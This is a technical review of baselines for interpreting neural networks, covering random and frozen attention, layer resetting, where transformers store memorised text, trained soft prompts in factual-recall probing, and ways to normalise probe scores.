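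Scores on the next five tasks can't be used to distinguish learned attention from random attention. In decimal addition, each digit has the same position in every problem, so a fixed attention pattern can always pass the right digits to the feed-forward layers. A plain running sum did badly on this task in Zhong and Andreas's experiments, probably because it weights all positions equally, while MixiT's random weights differ between positions and heads. On a task similar to the brackets task, the same running sum scored 97.3 per cent, about as high as any of the networks here. Dong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends largely on the words taken together. If so, a classifier that ignores word order would be another useful baseline for the Yelp score.

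Another weakness of the modular addition result is that Dong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for it, although they do for decimal addition and brackets. They sampled 40,000 pairs of numbers, about 11 per cent of those possible. If they measured accuracy on the training pairs, memorisation alone could produce 100 per cent.

MixiT's success also depends on having enough heads. With a width of 512, its accuracy on decimal addition rose from 34.70 per cent with 16 heads to 91.87 per cent with 256. Each head has its own random pattern, so more heads give the feed-forward layers more mixtures to use. A researcher who tried only 16 heads could have wrongly concluded that addition requires learned attention.

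MixiT solved decimal addition with 2, 8 and 16 layers, whereas an embedding-only network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent with 2 layers to about 23 per cent with 8 or 16. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to signals degrading as they pass through many unadjusted random layers. MixiT's attention pattern avoids this problem by design, but MixiT also trains its feed-forward layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

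### Language modelling with fixed attention

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the differences look smaller. On Wikipedia text, the perplexities are about 16 for the standard model, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. On the web text, they are about 21, 24 and 59.

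Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive, which fits its results on web text, where its perplexity is 12 per cent higher than the standard model's. On Wikipedia text, however, it is 34 per cent higher. Frozen-QK also processed 24 per cent more examples per second on the web text, so its results there would look somewhat better in a comparison at equal training time. MixiT's perplexity is more than two and a half times the standard model's on both datasets.

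Despite this large loss, some heads may not need attention that depends on the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads halfway through training a language model with 124 million weights. They chose the heads whose attention varied least between texts. At the end of training, perplexity was only 0.77 per cent higher than with ordinary attention. Choosing the same number of heads in each layer at random nearly doubled the increase.

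Which heads were replaced mattered more than the pattern that replaced them. When up to a quarter of the heads were replaced, random preferences for certain positions and distances did at most about 0.1 percentage points worse than each head's own average pattern. However, the other heads had half of the training run to adjust.

### How the claim about retrieval changed

Dong and colleagues first released their paper as *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes* (2025), and concluded in that version that a network needs trainable queries and keys to solve retrieval. When they varied the maximum number of pairs in a prompt, Frozen-QK's accuracy dropped at 40, while MixiT already performed poorly at 20. The third version, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, reports the 97.01 per cent for Frozen-QK with up to 30 pairs.

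The two results are compatible. The experiment with 40 pairs used two layers, four heads and a width of 1,024, so it shows a limit of random queries and keys at that size, not that retrieval is impossible without training them. Even the first version includes the induction head that formed in Frozen-QK. The evidence better supports the claim that retrieval requires attention that depends on the text, and that training the queries and keys lets a network of a given size handle more pairs.

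The third version also proves that one layer with random, frozen query and key matrices can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs, provided the inputs stay within a bounded range. The proof treats each head's output as a random feature and combines these features with trained weights. It sets no limit on the number of heads, so it can't be used to predict how many pairs a four-head network can handle.

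### Recomputing the memorisation results

The first title's claim that feed-forward layers memorise rests on a separate experiment. Dong and colleagues trained smaller networks on a random table like Zhong and Andreas's and also measured the bits memorised per trainable weight. The last column below gives this measure, recomputed from the accuracies and weight counts.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Bits memorised (thousands) | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
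|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 2,359 | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69 | 1,628 | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19 | 448 | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| MixiT | 67 | 1,581 | 724,736 | 2.18 |

The recomputed values match the paper's table, but the paper's text swaps two of them, giving 1.13 for Frozen-QK and 2.25 for Frozen-MLP. The weight counts confirm the table, because of the two variants, only Frozen-MLP would halve the number of trainable weights.

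The standard network reached 100 per cent accuracy, although the paper presents these accuracies as below 100 per cent and therefore as measures of capacity rather than just lower bounds. The network had memorised the whole table, and its score of 2.98 is the highest that a network with its number of weights could get on this test. It might have stored more with a larger table, so the losses from freezing may be larger than they appear.

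How much freezing reduces memorisation depends on the measure. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduces the number of memorised bits by 81 per cent, but the bits per trainable weight by only 62 per cent. Freezing the queries and keys reduces these by 31 and 25 per cent respectively.

Training the feed-forward layers adds the most bits in total. But the query and key matrices contain only 66,048 weights, and training them adds at least 731,000 bits, or 11 bits per additional weight, compared with at least 4.8 for the feed-forward layers. Trained attention probably helps the other weights store more, since the query and key weights are unlikely to hold 11 bits each. This fits Dong and colleagues' view that attention and feed-forward layers collaborate in memorisation.

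Part of the gap may also reflect learning speed. All four networks trained for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate of 0.005, but Rothermel and colleagues found that the best rate can depend on which layers are frozen. The standard network, Frozen-QK and MixiT all memorised the complete table with a width of 1,024 and tuned settings.

### Other parts can compensate

Frozen-QK succeeds at retrieval, so the task doesn't require learned query and key matrices. We can't infer from this what those matrices contain in an ordinary network or whether the network relies on them.

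*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) reports that a one-layer transformer can rely on a trained feed-forward layer even when the task doesn't require one. In one task, the network adds 7 to a three-digit number, one digit at a time. When the researchers froze the feed-forward layer at random values from the start, the network still reached 100 per cent accuracy. When they trained the whole network and then set the feed-forward output to zero, accuracy fell from 100 to 11.9 per cent, close to what guessing a digit would give.

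With its feed-forward layer frozen, Smithline and Mascioli's network reached only 3.9 per cent accuracy on addition modulo 113. This doesn't prove that modular addition needs learned feed-forward weights, because Zhong and Andreas's embedding-only network solved a similar task with every layer frozen. That network had two layers and a width of 1,024, while Smithline and Mascioli's had one layer and a width of 128, which may have given it too few random features.

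How a network divides a task between attention and feed-forward layers also depends on its architecture. Smithline and Mascioli replaced the ordinary feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, which sends each token to one of four smaller networks. This version also reached 100 per cent accuracy when adding 7, but it kept 44.3 per cent after they removed its feed-forward output, because attention had taken over more of the task.

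The shift didn't depend on training the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts. With the router frozen at random values, the network kept 49.1 per cent, and the difference from the trained router was well within the variation between seeds. Much of the shift came from splitting the layer, and part of it came from giving each token a smaller feed-forward network. A single network a quarter as wide as the original kept 23.7 per cent.

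### Resetting a layer after training

To test whether an ordinary network relies on what a layer has learned, researchers can train the whole network and then randomise that layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, did this in two ways, without retraining. Re-initialisation restores the layer's values from before training, while re-randomisation draws new ones. They called a layer ambient if the change made little difference and critical if performance collapsed.

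In a network with three hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's trained weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial random weights did comparable damage only in the first layer. The initial weights contain no more information about digits than new random ones, but the rest of the network had adapted to them during training.

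Re-initialisation removes what the layer learned but keeps the starting values that the other layers adapted to during training. Re-randomisation replaces those values too, which breaks the fit between layers, so a collapse in performance isn't evidence that the layer learned anything. For example, new random query and key matrices would probably ruin the performance of a trained Frozen-QK network, even though the original matrices were never trained.

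Zhang and colleagues also compared resetting, freezing and removing layers. They used ResNets, image networks in which each block adds its output to a running total, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The "one block reset" column averages the results of re-initialising single blocks separately, while the last two columns apply to all of these blocks at once.

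| Network | Normal (%) | One block reset (%) | Blocks frozen from the start (%) | Blocks removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting one block of ResNet152 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but the blocks can still matter together. In the smaller CIFAR-10 experiments, the deeper networks failed when Zhang and colleagues reset all these blocks at once, although resetting a well-chosen half did much less harm. Freezing the blocks from the start was far less damaging than resetting them together after training. The blocks hold random values in both cases, but the other layers learned to work around them only in the frozen network, so the gap between the two results directly measures this compensation.

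The removal column shows whether the frozen random layers help. In the two deeper networks, they lower the error by more than 5 points compared with removing them, so the rest of the network is using their random processing. In ResNet50, the error is higher with the frozen blocks than without them. On CIFAR-10, the deeper networks do about equally well with or without the frozen blocks, so good results with them mainly show that the task didn't need those blocks.

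Frozen-MLP's perfect retrieval score also doesn't show whether the random feed-forward layers contributed or attention solved the task without them. Testing a version with no feed-forward layers would help settle this, and Bietti and colleagues' attention-only network suggests that attention might be enough.

Zhang and colleagues studied only image networks. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) applied both resets to Conformers, speech-recognition networks that combine attention with convolution. Larger models had more ambient layers, and in the largest model several layers could be re-randomised with little loss of accuracy in all five training runs. A model with batch normalisation was less robust than the same model with group normalisation, so a layer's apparent importance partly reflects the architecture around it.

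### Where transformers store memorised sequences

Researchers can also replace a trained layer's weights with its weights from earlier in training. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used this method to find where one-layer transformers store random sequences of 100 bits. They trained a network on one set of 100,000 sequences, switched to a new set halfway through, and continued until the network had forgotten the first set. They then combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch.

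Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set's sequences better than chance. The old feed-forward weights must have supplied the information, because the network with the new feed-forward weights had lost it. But above-chance accuracy doesn't show that the old feed-forward weights held all of the information. The natural control would be to combine the old attention weights with the new feed-forward weights.

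The researchers also tested what trained attention contributes. Every 50 training steps, they copied the network, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward layers on new sequences. Copies from later in training memorised the new sequences better. The frozen attention had not been trained on these sequences, so it must have helped in a general way, perhaps by making different sequences easier to tell apart. But the later copies also started with feed-forward weights that had been trained for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

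Nguyen and colleagues call this faster learning of new sequences meta-memorisation. Their largest one-layer network could memorise some new sequences after a single presentation. If trained attention speeds up storage in this way, that would help explain why Dong and colleagues' standard network memorised so much more in 10,000 steps than Frozen-QK did.

As a baseline, Nguyen and colleagues set the attention weights to zero throughout training, and the network failed to learn the sequences. It could hardly have succeeded, because the feed-forward layers had no information about the order of the earlier bits. A fixed random pattern like MixiT's would be a better baseline, because it would pass on a different mixture of bits for each sequence and isolate the benefit of *learned* attention.

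Across model sizes, the number of memorised sequences grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at 0.5 to 1 bits per weight. This is well below the 2.98 bits per weight in Dong and colleagues' standard network, but the measurements differ. Nguyen and colleagues showed the network some sequences far more often than others, and counted a sequence as memorised only if the network predicted at least 90 per cent of its bits correctly, so partly memorised sequences added nothing to the total.

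The closest freezing experiment on ordinary text is in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024). They continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on its usual data, with new passages inserted at regular intervals. In one version they trained only the feed-forward layers, in another only the attention heads, and in a third the whole model. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the version with frozen attention memorised about 40 tokens in a row, roughly 80 per cent as many as the fully trained version. When a passage appeared once in every 50,000, neither partly frozen version memorised it.

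The frozen attention in this experiment had been pretrained on general text, so the result shows that learned attention can be reused to memorise new passages if they appear often enough. It can't show that random attention would suffice. Huang and colleagues also conclude that trainable feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for this kind of memorisation. The attention heads have only half as many weights as the feed-forward layers, but lack of capacity probably doesn't explain their failure. Ten passages of 256 tokens contain about 40,000 bits, and the attention heads have about 27 million weights. They may need more repetitions, or be poorly suited to storing text when everything around them is frozen.

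## Trained prompts and claims that a model recalls facts

Huang and colleagues tested memorisation by training weights inside the network. Researchers can also freeze every weight of a pretrained model and train only a few vectors added to its input alongside the question. These vectors can greatly raise the model's score on a test of factual recall, but some of the extra correct answers may come from the vectors rather than the model.

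### A probe at the input

A trained prompt replaces some of a prompt's word embeddings with vectors that need not match any word. The researcher runs the model on questions with known answers and adjusts only these vectors to reduce the loss, −log P(answer). After training the vectors on many questions of one kind, such as birthplaces, the researcher uses the same vectors with every new question of that kind.

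The trained vectors act as a probe at the input instead of the output. The model's own unembedding gives the answer, so the readout is fixed. In the 65-token example, a fixed readout meant that the associations had to be in the matrix. That doesn't follow here, because training fits the vectors to the answers, and attention carries information from them to the position where the model answers. Even if the model stores no facts, the vectors can push it towards one default answer by adding the same thing for every question. They can also link particular words to particular answers if their effect varies with the words in the question. Embedding-only training steers frozen layers in a similar way, but with far more trainable weights.

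### The facts and the prompts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much trained prompts contribute by themselves. They used 34,039 facts from the LAMA benchmark, covering 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. They tested a version of BERT with 110 million weights, which fills in a blank in a sentence. They counted an answer as correct if BERT ranked it above every other word in the benchmark's vocabulary.

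They compared four kinds of prompt:

- LAMA's own handwritten sentences, one for each relation.
- LPAQA, which collects and paraphrases sentences and keeps those that work best on training facts.
- AutoPrompt, which searches for sequences of ordinary tokens that make the right answers likely. The results are often nonsense.
- OptiPrompt, their own method, which trains the vectors directly. The basic version puts five vectors between the subject and the blank, which makes 5 × 768 = 3,840 trainable numbers per relation. The best version starts from the embeddings of the handwritten sentence.

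OptiPrompt used 800 training facts per relation and another 200 for development, none of them in the test set. The handwritten prompts scored 31.1 per cent, LPAQA 34.1, AutoPrompt 42.2 and OptiPrompt 48.6.

Earlier researchers had treated such scores as a lower bound on the facts a model encodes, and better prompts could raise that bound. On that view, OptiPrompt had found another 6.4 per cent of the facts in BERT. The view assumes that the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts. For example, learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help predict where John Donne was born.

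Zhong and colleagues found that the training facts help predict the answers. Always choosing a relation's most common training answer scores 17.3 per cent without a language model, because some answers are very common. For example, the native language is French in 60 per cent of cases, and the continent is Antarctica in 72 per cent. A simple classifier that links words in the subject's name to answers scores 24.6 per cent. It learns that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

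### Prompting a randomised BERT

To test whether prompts exploit these regularities, the researchers trained new prompts on two randomised versions of BERT. One had all its weights randomised, and the other had random token embeddings but kept its pretrained layers. BERT uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score answers, so the second control also randomised the output vectors.

They also fine-tuned all the weights of both networks on the same facts to see how much a more flexible learner could get from the training answers. These results average the paper's scores over the 41 relations.

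| What was trained | All weights random at the start (%) | Only embeddings random at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| The whole network | 21.0 | 25.8 |

OptiPrompt scores about a third as high on BERT with all weights random as it does on pretrained BERT. The random network stores no facts, so its correct answers must come from regularities in the training data. Always predicting the most common training answer accounts for 15.9 of its 16.6 points. More than half of the remainder comes from the relation for languages spoken, where the prompt led the network to predict English for some people and French for others. The researchers couldn't tell whether these predictions depended on the people's names or were guesses in roughly the right proportions.

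When only the embeddings are random, the pretrained layers may also contribute to the score. On the relation "applies to jurisdiction", OptiPrompt scored 42.8 per cent with random embeddings but only 9.6 per cent with all weights random. Many of this relation's answers appear in the question. For example, the answer for "Governor of Tasmania" is "Tasmania". The pretrained layers may be able to copy a word to the blank even when its embedding is random, so the higher score doesn't show that they hold facts about Tasmania.

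The averages hide large differences between relations.

| Relation | Pretrained, handwritten prompt (%) | Pretrained, OptiPrompt (%) | All weights random, OptiPrompt (%) | All weights random, then fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Capital | 62.1 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manufacturer | 85.5 | 87.3 | 8.9 | 70.2 |

A network with no knowledge scores 72.3 per cent on continents by always answering Antarctica, so OptiPrompt's large gain over the handwritten prompt on this task does not show that it uncovers more knowledge. No single answer works for capitals, so correct answers must come from pretrained BERT, and the trained prompt does no better than the handwritten one.

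The manufacturer results show that the random-model score can be too low as a baseline. OptiPrompt gets only the most common answer from the random network, but fine-tuning the same network reaches 70.2 per cent by linking product names to companies. A prompt on pretrained BERT might use those links too.

### Which facts can be credited to BERT?

Zhong and colleagues then divided the test set into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact was easy if the word-based classifier or either of the two fine-tuned random networks could predict it from the training data, and hard otherwise.

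| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts (%) | 23,493 hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt improves on the handwritten prompts by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 points on hard ones, so much of its advantage comes from facts that can be guessed from the training data. Its lead over AutoPrompt is more even, at 7.4 points on easy facts and 6.3 on hard ones.

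There is a good case for crediting BERT with many of the hard facts. The handwritten prompts, which involve no training on the answers, still get 24.3 per cent of them right. Some of OptiPrompt's answers are also quite specific. It correctly placed Francis Hagerup's work in Oslo and William Lyon Mackenzie King's in Ottawa, rather than in London, the most common training answer. AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen and Montreal.

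BERT may not be recalling all of the "hard" facts it predicts correctly. Facts count as hard if three models failed to predict them from the training data, but the researchers acknowledge that another model might succeed. BERT may also predict an answer from a name, for example that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome. BERT learned that association in pretraining, but it isn't a stored fact about the person.

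A pretrained network may also be easier to steer towards the training answers than a random one. AutoPrompt got nothing right on the fully random network. On pretrained BERT, for six relations, it found prompts that produce the most common training answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One prompt, which includes the words "explorers voting municipal", makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

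Li and colleagues' trained prefix on GPT-2 shows the same weakness in the baseline. The prefix beat both ordinary probes on all five language tasks when the model was pretrained, but on the random model it never beat always guessing the most common label by more than 0.6 points. For named entities, it scored 15.9 per cent, the same as guessing the most common label, while a linear probe on the same random network reached 29.8 per cent. The random network's activity therefore contained usable information that the prefix did not use.

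Subtracting the random model's score can also underestimate how many facts BERT stores. BERT may still store a fact that can be guessed from the training data, and it gets 41.5 per cent of the easy facts right with handwritten prompts. The controls support the conclusion that BERT supplies many of the answers, but they can't show how many facts it stores. The clearest evidence comes from relations like capitals, where the training answers are almost no help.

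The controls also help compare models. On a slightly different set of facts, OptiPrompt scored 50.8 per cent with the original BERT and 52.7 per cent with one three times as large. With random weights, the larger network did slightly worse (19.3 against 19.9 per cent). Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger model may store another 1 or 2 per cent of the facts, although this again assumes that pretraining doesn't make the larger model easier to steer.

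### How much text one vector can carry

OptiPrompt's vectors have to work for subjects that were not in the training data. A vector trained for one particular text can instead hold the text itself. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text fits. They put a separate trainable vector in front of each text and adjusted it until a frozen language model, given the correct preceding tokens at every step, predicted the text's tokens with 99 per cent accuracy.

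The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Tokens gained" excludes tokens the model predicts correctly without the vector. "Information gained" is the reduction in total loss, in bits.

| Text | Longest text (tokens) | Tokens gained, on average | Information gained, on average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

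The vector adds nearly the same amount of information in all three cases. Prose can be longer because the model already predicts much of it. The random words work much like a control task, because the model can't have learned their order in pretraining, so the vector has to supply it.

A trained vector can make the model reproduce the fan fiction as well as it reproduces the books, even though the fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late to be in the model's training data. Getting a model to reproduce a text with a trained vector is therefore not evidence that the model had memorised the text.

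A default answer takes up very little of this capacity. Choosing one of 1,000 possible answers takes about 10 bits, while one input vector gave Pythia-160M about 500 bits of information on random words. Pythia-160M's input vectors have 768 numbers, like those of the BERT model in the LAMA experiments, but the two models differ, so this is only a rough guide to what OptiPrompt's vectors can hold.

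With 16 trained vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, and capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of items a transformer can memorise through a trained prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length.

Kuratov and colleagues randomised the text but not the model's weights, so their experiment doesn't show how well an untrained network could decode such a vector. The frozen model clearly matters, because the longest random texts that Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced were 139 and 316 tokens respectively, even though their input vectors are the same size.

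In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut pretrained models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to compensate for the missing layers. A single vector encoded 119 tokens of prose for a one-layer version of Qwen3-8B, 625 for an eight-layer version and 774 for the full 36-layer model. Repeating the test with random-weight layers would show how much of this capacity comes from training rather than the architecture.

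Tarasov and colleagues also found that 99 per cent accuracy can be misleading, because a model generating text freely continues from its own output, and one early mistake can ruin everything after it. On texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 99.96 per cent accuracy when given the correct preceding tokens, but 40.44 per cent when generating freely. Capacity was still large when they lengthened each text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at every stage, with a single vector carrying 1,438 tokens on average.

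These vectors can also interfere with the model's other abilities. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose the right continuation of a passage. Adding a vector that encoded the passage lowered its accuracy from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, even though the passage was still in the prompt. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector steers the model towards particular tokens without giving it information it can use flexibly.

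Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, trained two vectors and repeated one of them to fill the input. Llama-3.1-8B then produced up to 724 tokens of prose, or 512 tokens of random words, in a single pass, without taking any of its own output as input.

### Models that never saw the facts

Another baseline is a pretrained model that has never seen the facts in question. It avoids the main weakness of random weights, because training prompts for it should be about as easy as training them for the model under test.

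In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to examine tests of unlearning, which aims to remove particular information from a trained model. The tests train input vectors until the model gives the supposedly removed answer. If this is no harder than it was before unlearning, the information still seems to be in the model.

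The facts were about invented authors, so the original Llama 2 could not have learned them. It needed an average of 3.07 trained vectors to give the answers. A version trained on the facts needed 2.95, and versions that had then undergone unlearning needed 3.06 to 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. Someone using this test would therefore have wrongly concluded that the original model had learned the facts. A single trained vector could also make a model output 150 random characters.

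Unlike OptiPrompt, this test trains the vectors on the same answer it then counts as recalled, so the vectors can contain the answer. This matters for any definition of stored knowledge that requires only one successful prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in any of several priming contexts, such as the source text cut off just before the answer. Such a definition can work with ordinary text, but if it allowed trained vectors, nearly any short statement would count as encoded, whether true or false.

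Optimised wording can cause the same problem. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, searched for prompts that would make Llama 2 13B produce a famous ice hockey quotation. The search succeeded, but it also succeeded for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training. They therefore score each text alongside *N* similar texts that the model never trained on, and calculate

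p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small p is evidence of memorisation if the comparison texts are well matched. The same reasoning applies to ranking a trained network against several random ones.

Claims that a model recalls a text need a baseline even when the prompt is ordinary rather than trained. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens about 24 per cent as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it. Cooper and colleagues attribute that share of the apparent memorisation to the text being predictable.

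*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) controls the content of the prompt instead. Giving models the first token of the correct answer raised their accuracy on factual questions by about 18 points on average. A random first token lowered it by 22.7 points, with drops in all 16 models. The gain therefore depends on having the right token. But a wrong first token usually rules out a correct answer, so accuracy would almost always drop. The right token may also narrow the possibilities enough for a model to guess an answer it hasn't stored. Giving the same hint to a comparable model that never saw the facts would show how much of the 18-point gain comes from guessing.

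## From a score and its baselines to a claim

A researcher can combine a score and a baseline in several ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Difference, share and gain

The raw difference is the score minus the baseline. The share of the gap closed is this difference divided by the distance between the baseline and the highest possible score. The gain from adding the activity compares a probe that receives only the baseline input with one that also receives the network's activity.

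Suppose researchers probe two language models for parts of speech, each in a different language. Their baseline is a probe whose only input is the word itself. The numbers below are invented.

| | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 70 | 80 |
| Activity alone | 82 | 90 |
| Word and activity together | 83 | 96 |
| Highest possible score | 100 | 100 |
| **Raw difference** | 12 | 10 |
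| **Share of the gap closed** | 40 | 50 |
| **Gain from adding the activity** | 13 | 16 |

Model A has the larger raw difference, but model B is ahead on the other two measures. A word's identity predicts its part of speech better in B's language, so B could add at most 20 points, and it added 10. B's activity has also lost some information about which word is present. Giving the probe the word's identity as well raises accuracy by 6 points for B, compared with 1 point for A.

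If two models have the same baseline and the same highest possible score, the difference and the share rank them in the same order. The share is therefore most useful for comparing results across datasets or tasks. The gain can produce a different ranking even on the same data, because it doesn't penalise a network for discarding what the baseline already provides.

Raw differences shrink near 100 per cent because there are few errors left to remove. An improvement from 98 to 99 per cent halves the errors, while one from 70 to 71 per cent removes a thirtieth. The share accounts for this but, as with the MNIST results, becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a baseline of 98 per cent and a score of 99, the share is 50 per cent, but it falls to 33 if the baseline is half a point higher and rises to 60 if it is half a point lower.

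Accuracy near its limit can also hide changes in the network. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes to separate pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" at 37 points early in a language model's training. Average accuracy reached about 95 per cent after 4,000 steps and barely changed over the next 33,000. The paper proposes adding random noise to the model's activations and recording how much it takes to bring the probe's accuracy below 60 per cent. Three versions of the model, fine-tuned on different texts, had nearly equal peak accuracies of 74 to 75 per cent, but their average noise tolerance ranged from 5.63 to 7.38.

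Measurements of noise tolerance also need to be corrected for activation size. Activations in the late layers were about eight times as large as in the early ones, so the same noise disturbed them less. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the noise for each layer, the late layers' advantage fell from 7–15× to about 2×. A comparison between a trained and a random network would need the same correction, because their activations can also differ in size.

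### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the gain from adding the activity to a baseline. Its example is a network whose activity encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it uncertain. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this activity would score lower than a probe on the word. The raw difference would be negative even though the activity contains useful information from context.

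Their method joins the baseline vector B and the activity H into one long vector and computes

gain = score on [B; H] − score on [B; 0],

where the zeros fill the place of the missing activity. With negative log loss as the score, the gain estimates how much information H adds to B for a chosen type of probe. Limiting the type of probe avoids the problem with mutual information, which is the same for any two networks that keep every input distinct. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a linear probe can use only the original.

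Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer beats its second on parts of speech only because it gives a probe easier access to the word. The method settled this question. With the embeddings as the baseline, the raw differences were 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, a lead of 0.04. The gains were 0.22 and 0.20, a lead of 0.02, so easier access to the word explains roughly half of the first layer's lead. For grammatical dependencies, the lead shrank only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

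In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, the raw difference suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The gain showed that mainly the information already in the embeddings fades, while the information the network adds from context persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two measures showed the same pattern.

B could be the activity of an untrained network instead of the embeddings. The gain would then measure what the trained network adds to what the architecture provides without learning.

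### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Calculating the share of the gap closed requires a highest possible score, and 100 per cent is often the wrong choice because the input may not determine the answer. Belinkov notes that researchers have used human performance, the best published result, or a model trained directly on the property as an upper bound. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) defines both ends of the scale by how well different parts of the input can predict the answer.

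The definitions use R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, O a restricted part of the input, and I the full input. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over all inputs. The floor is therefore the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from I. The difference between them is the headroom. The normalised score is

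U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative. It can't exceed the ceiling, except through sampling error, because the network, trained or not, computes its activity from I.

Garg tested the method on transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies into one estimate. Study *i* reports an effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the random error in xᵢ. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that is not given to the network. The best weight for each study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so to weight the studies well, the network has to infer τ² from how widely the reported effects scatter. The probe predicts the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O contains only the sampling variances, while I contains both the sampling variances and the reported effects.

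Garg trained the networks on data in which differences between studies usually caused more variation than sampling error did, then tested them on data dominated by sampling error. Because the simulation's rules are known, numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling. The table shows the results for the largest network.

| | Training conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
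| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score fell by even more, so the drop alone doesn't show that the network's representation failed. The small rise in U is well within the variation between the five training runs, so the result supports only the claim that the share didn't fall.

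Headroom can disappear because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. The floor rises when the target stops depending on the hidden quantity. For example, as τ² rises from 0 to 0.5, the weight of a study with a sampling variance of 0.1 falls from 10 to 1.7. If the sampling variance is 5, the weight falls only from 0.20 to 0.18, so it barely depends on τ². The ceiling falls when the input stops revealing the hidden quantity. In this test, the lower ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the lost headroom.

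The network's prediction error also rose twelvefold. It had been within 3 per cent of the error of a reference method that knows τ², and rose to about twice that method's error. Some of this increase is unavoidable because the network doesn't know τ², but Garg didn't calculate the lowest error possible from the network's actual inputs. The stable share therefore shows that a probe could still read the information, but not whether the network still used it well.

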